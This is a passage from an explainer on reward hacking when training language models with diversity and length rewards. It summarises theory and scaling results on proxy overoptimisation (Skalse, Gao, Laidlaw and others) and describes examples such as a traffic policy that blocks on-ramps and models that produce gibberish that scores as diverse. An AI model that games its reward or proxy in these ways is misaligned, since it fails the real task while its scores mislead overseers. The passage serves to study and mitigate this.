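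Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by three different length penalties. If the annotators chose three words and the model lists nine, the penalties reduce the reward to 14%, 33% or 50% of its value. All three stopped the overlong lists, and the test score fell only slightly, from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The strictest penalty caused what they call "reward degradation", so they prefer the other two. Oddly, the mildest penalty gives no reward to a list of two or more words if the annotators chose only one, because it divides the logarithm of the annotators' word count, which is then zero, by the logarithm of the model's.

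The reward was useful despite this flaw. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 62.52 by between five and six points, with or without a penalty. But the test used the same formula as the reward, so it didn't penalize redundant words either. Scores fell slightly on tests that only required classifying a person's feelings as positive or negative. Lian and colleagues attribute this partly to the model naming subtle emotions where a simple label would do.

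### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a proxy could ever make the true result worse. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions, such as the probabilities a language model gives to each next token. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

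proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

where each value is an average over everything the policy might do.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Suppose it always follows a fixed plan. Rewarding it for only the attic and bedroom is safe, because no plan that earns more reward cleans fewer rooms. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning both other rooms. They prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that doesn't rank every policy exactly as the true reward does.

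This changes when the robot can choose at random, as a language model does. Consider three possible responses to a prompt:

| Response | Ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 300 |
| C | 4 | 400 |

The score ranks the responses correctly, but a model can still raise its average score while producing fewer ideas on average. A model that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 2.5 ideas and a score of 250. If it switches to always writing B, it averages 2 ideas and a score of 300.

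Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is unavoidable when all stochastic policies are available, unless the proxy and the true reward rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. Considering only policies with near-maximal proxy reward does not prevent it.

This result does not mean that training will lead to hacking. In the example, a model that fully maximised the score would write C, which is also the best response. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. For instance, a behaviour with a low score and excellent results can make a proxy count as hackable, even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find that behaviour.

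The theorem also covers only some diversity rewards, because it assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The distinct-state count meets both assumptions, since the state includes everything written so far and responses have a maximum length. DIVER and DQO violate the second assumption because the reward for a response depends on the model's other responses. A real network can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible policies, and the theorem does not establish what happens within such a fraction.

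DIVER nevertheless showed the reversal in the definition, since its own scores rose during training while the number of strategies fell.

### How far optimisation can go

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when reward models fail as proxies. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimised responses for the smaller models' scores. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose at first and later fell.

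They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original models. When they used *best-of-n*, which samples n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold reward followed

d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The proxy score can keep rising throughout, so it gives no warning of the peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, which makes it more than a description of data they had already seen.

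Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings half a point of true reward on average, so optimisation raises the true reward more slowly than the proxy but doesn't lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline in true reward they observed needs another explanation, such as errors that don't behave like this noise. Diversity scores have such errors, since random characters score very high but have no value.

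*Direct alignment* methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, have the same problem. Using GPT-4's judgments as the standard, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

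More recent work has examined whether better data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original model. Once K is much larger than log M, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit. By the formula alone, 300,000 comparisons allow only about 40% more improvement than 600 do.

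The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted curve fitted well, although for the smallest proxy a curve based on log M without the square root fitted about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a model on the reward, so the law still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

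These results are only an analogy for diversity rewards. A learned classifier such as DARLING's, which was trained on 1,000 labelled pairs, might improve slowly with more labels, but a formula that counts n-grams isn't trained on data, so more data can't improve it.

Researchers also disagree about how general the rise and fall is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among sampled responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't guarantee any particular pattern. If a proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, selecting by it does no harm, because it still ranks the responses correctly. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on whether they favour the behaviour that optimisation encourages.

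### Correlation before training

The best argument for crude diversity scores is that they often track real variety. The usual scores could distinguish solutions that used one strategy from solutions that used two, and in DIVER's preliminary experiment, selecting more varied responses improved the trained model. Several diversity rewards also raised accuracy. A crude score that correlates moderately with real variety may therefore be useful, particularly if training stops early or the score is used only to select among responses the model already writes.

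Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from this situation in *Correlated Proxies*. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under an original "base" policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true reward. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also notes.

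In one test, a program controlled some of the cars in a traffic simulator and was rewarded for raising the average speed. Speed seems a reasonable proxy for short journeys because the two go together among ordinary drivers. The program raised the average by blocking the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while other drivers waited indefinitely. The correlation between speed and short journeys came from drivers who hardly ever block a ramp. Similarly, correlations between n-gram counts and ideas come from text whose authors had no reason to write random characters.

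Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Here χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did.

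At least for a score that rates each response separately, the formula shows how much improvement light pressure guarantees. If the scores follow a normal distribution, keeping the higher-scoring half of a model's responses raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations and gives a χ² of 1. If the correlation between the score and real variety is 0.8, real variety must then rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.6, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement, although one is still likely.

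Under heavier optimization pressure, even a strong correlation no longer guarantees a benefit. If training raises the frequency of one kind of irrelevant text from one response in a million to one in ten, χ² is about 10,000. With a correlation of r = 0.8, the proxy would then have to rise by more than 60 standard deviations for the formula to guarantee any benefit.

Penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour can help limit reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and scored it with a larger one, which stood in for people. Without any penalty, the score from the larger model fell from 16.37 to 9.16. It rose to 16.81 with the best setting of an ordinary KL penalty and to 16.94 with a χ² penalty. Given enough training, though, a model could exploit the larger reward model too. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acted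 much like stopping training early, which would also avoid the later decline in score.

A χ² penalty should strongly discourage strange text but leave the model fairly free to raise its diversity score by rewording. If a model starts using an alternative notation in 60% of its responses instead of 10%, χ² is only 2.8, compared with 10,000 for the irrelevant text. A KL penalty would hardly distinguish between the two in this example, because the KL divergence is 0.75 for the notation and 1.06 for the irrelevant text.
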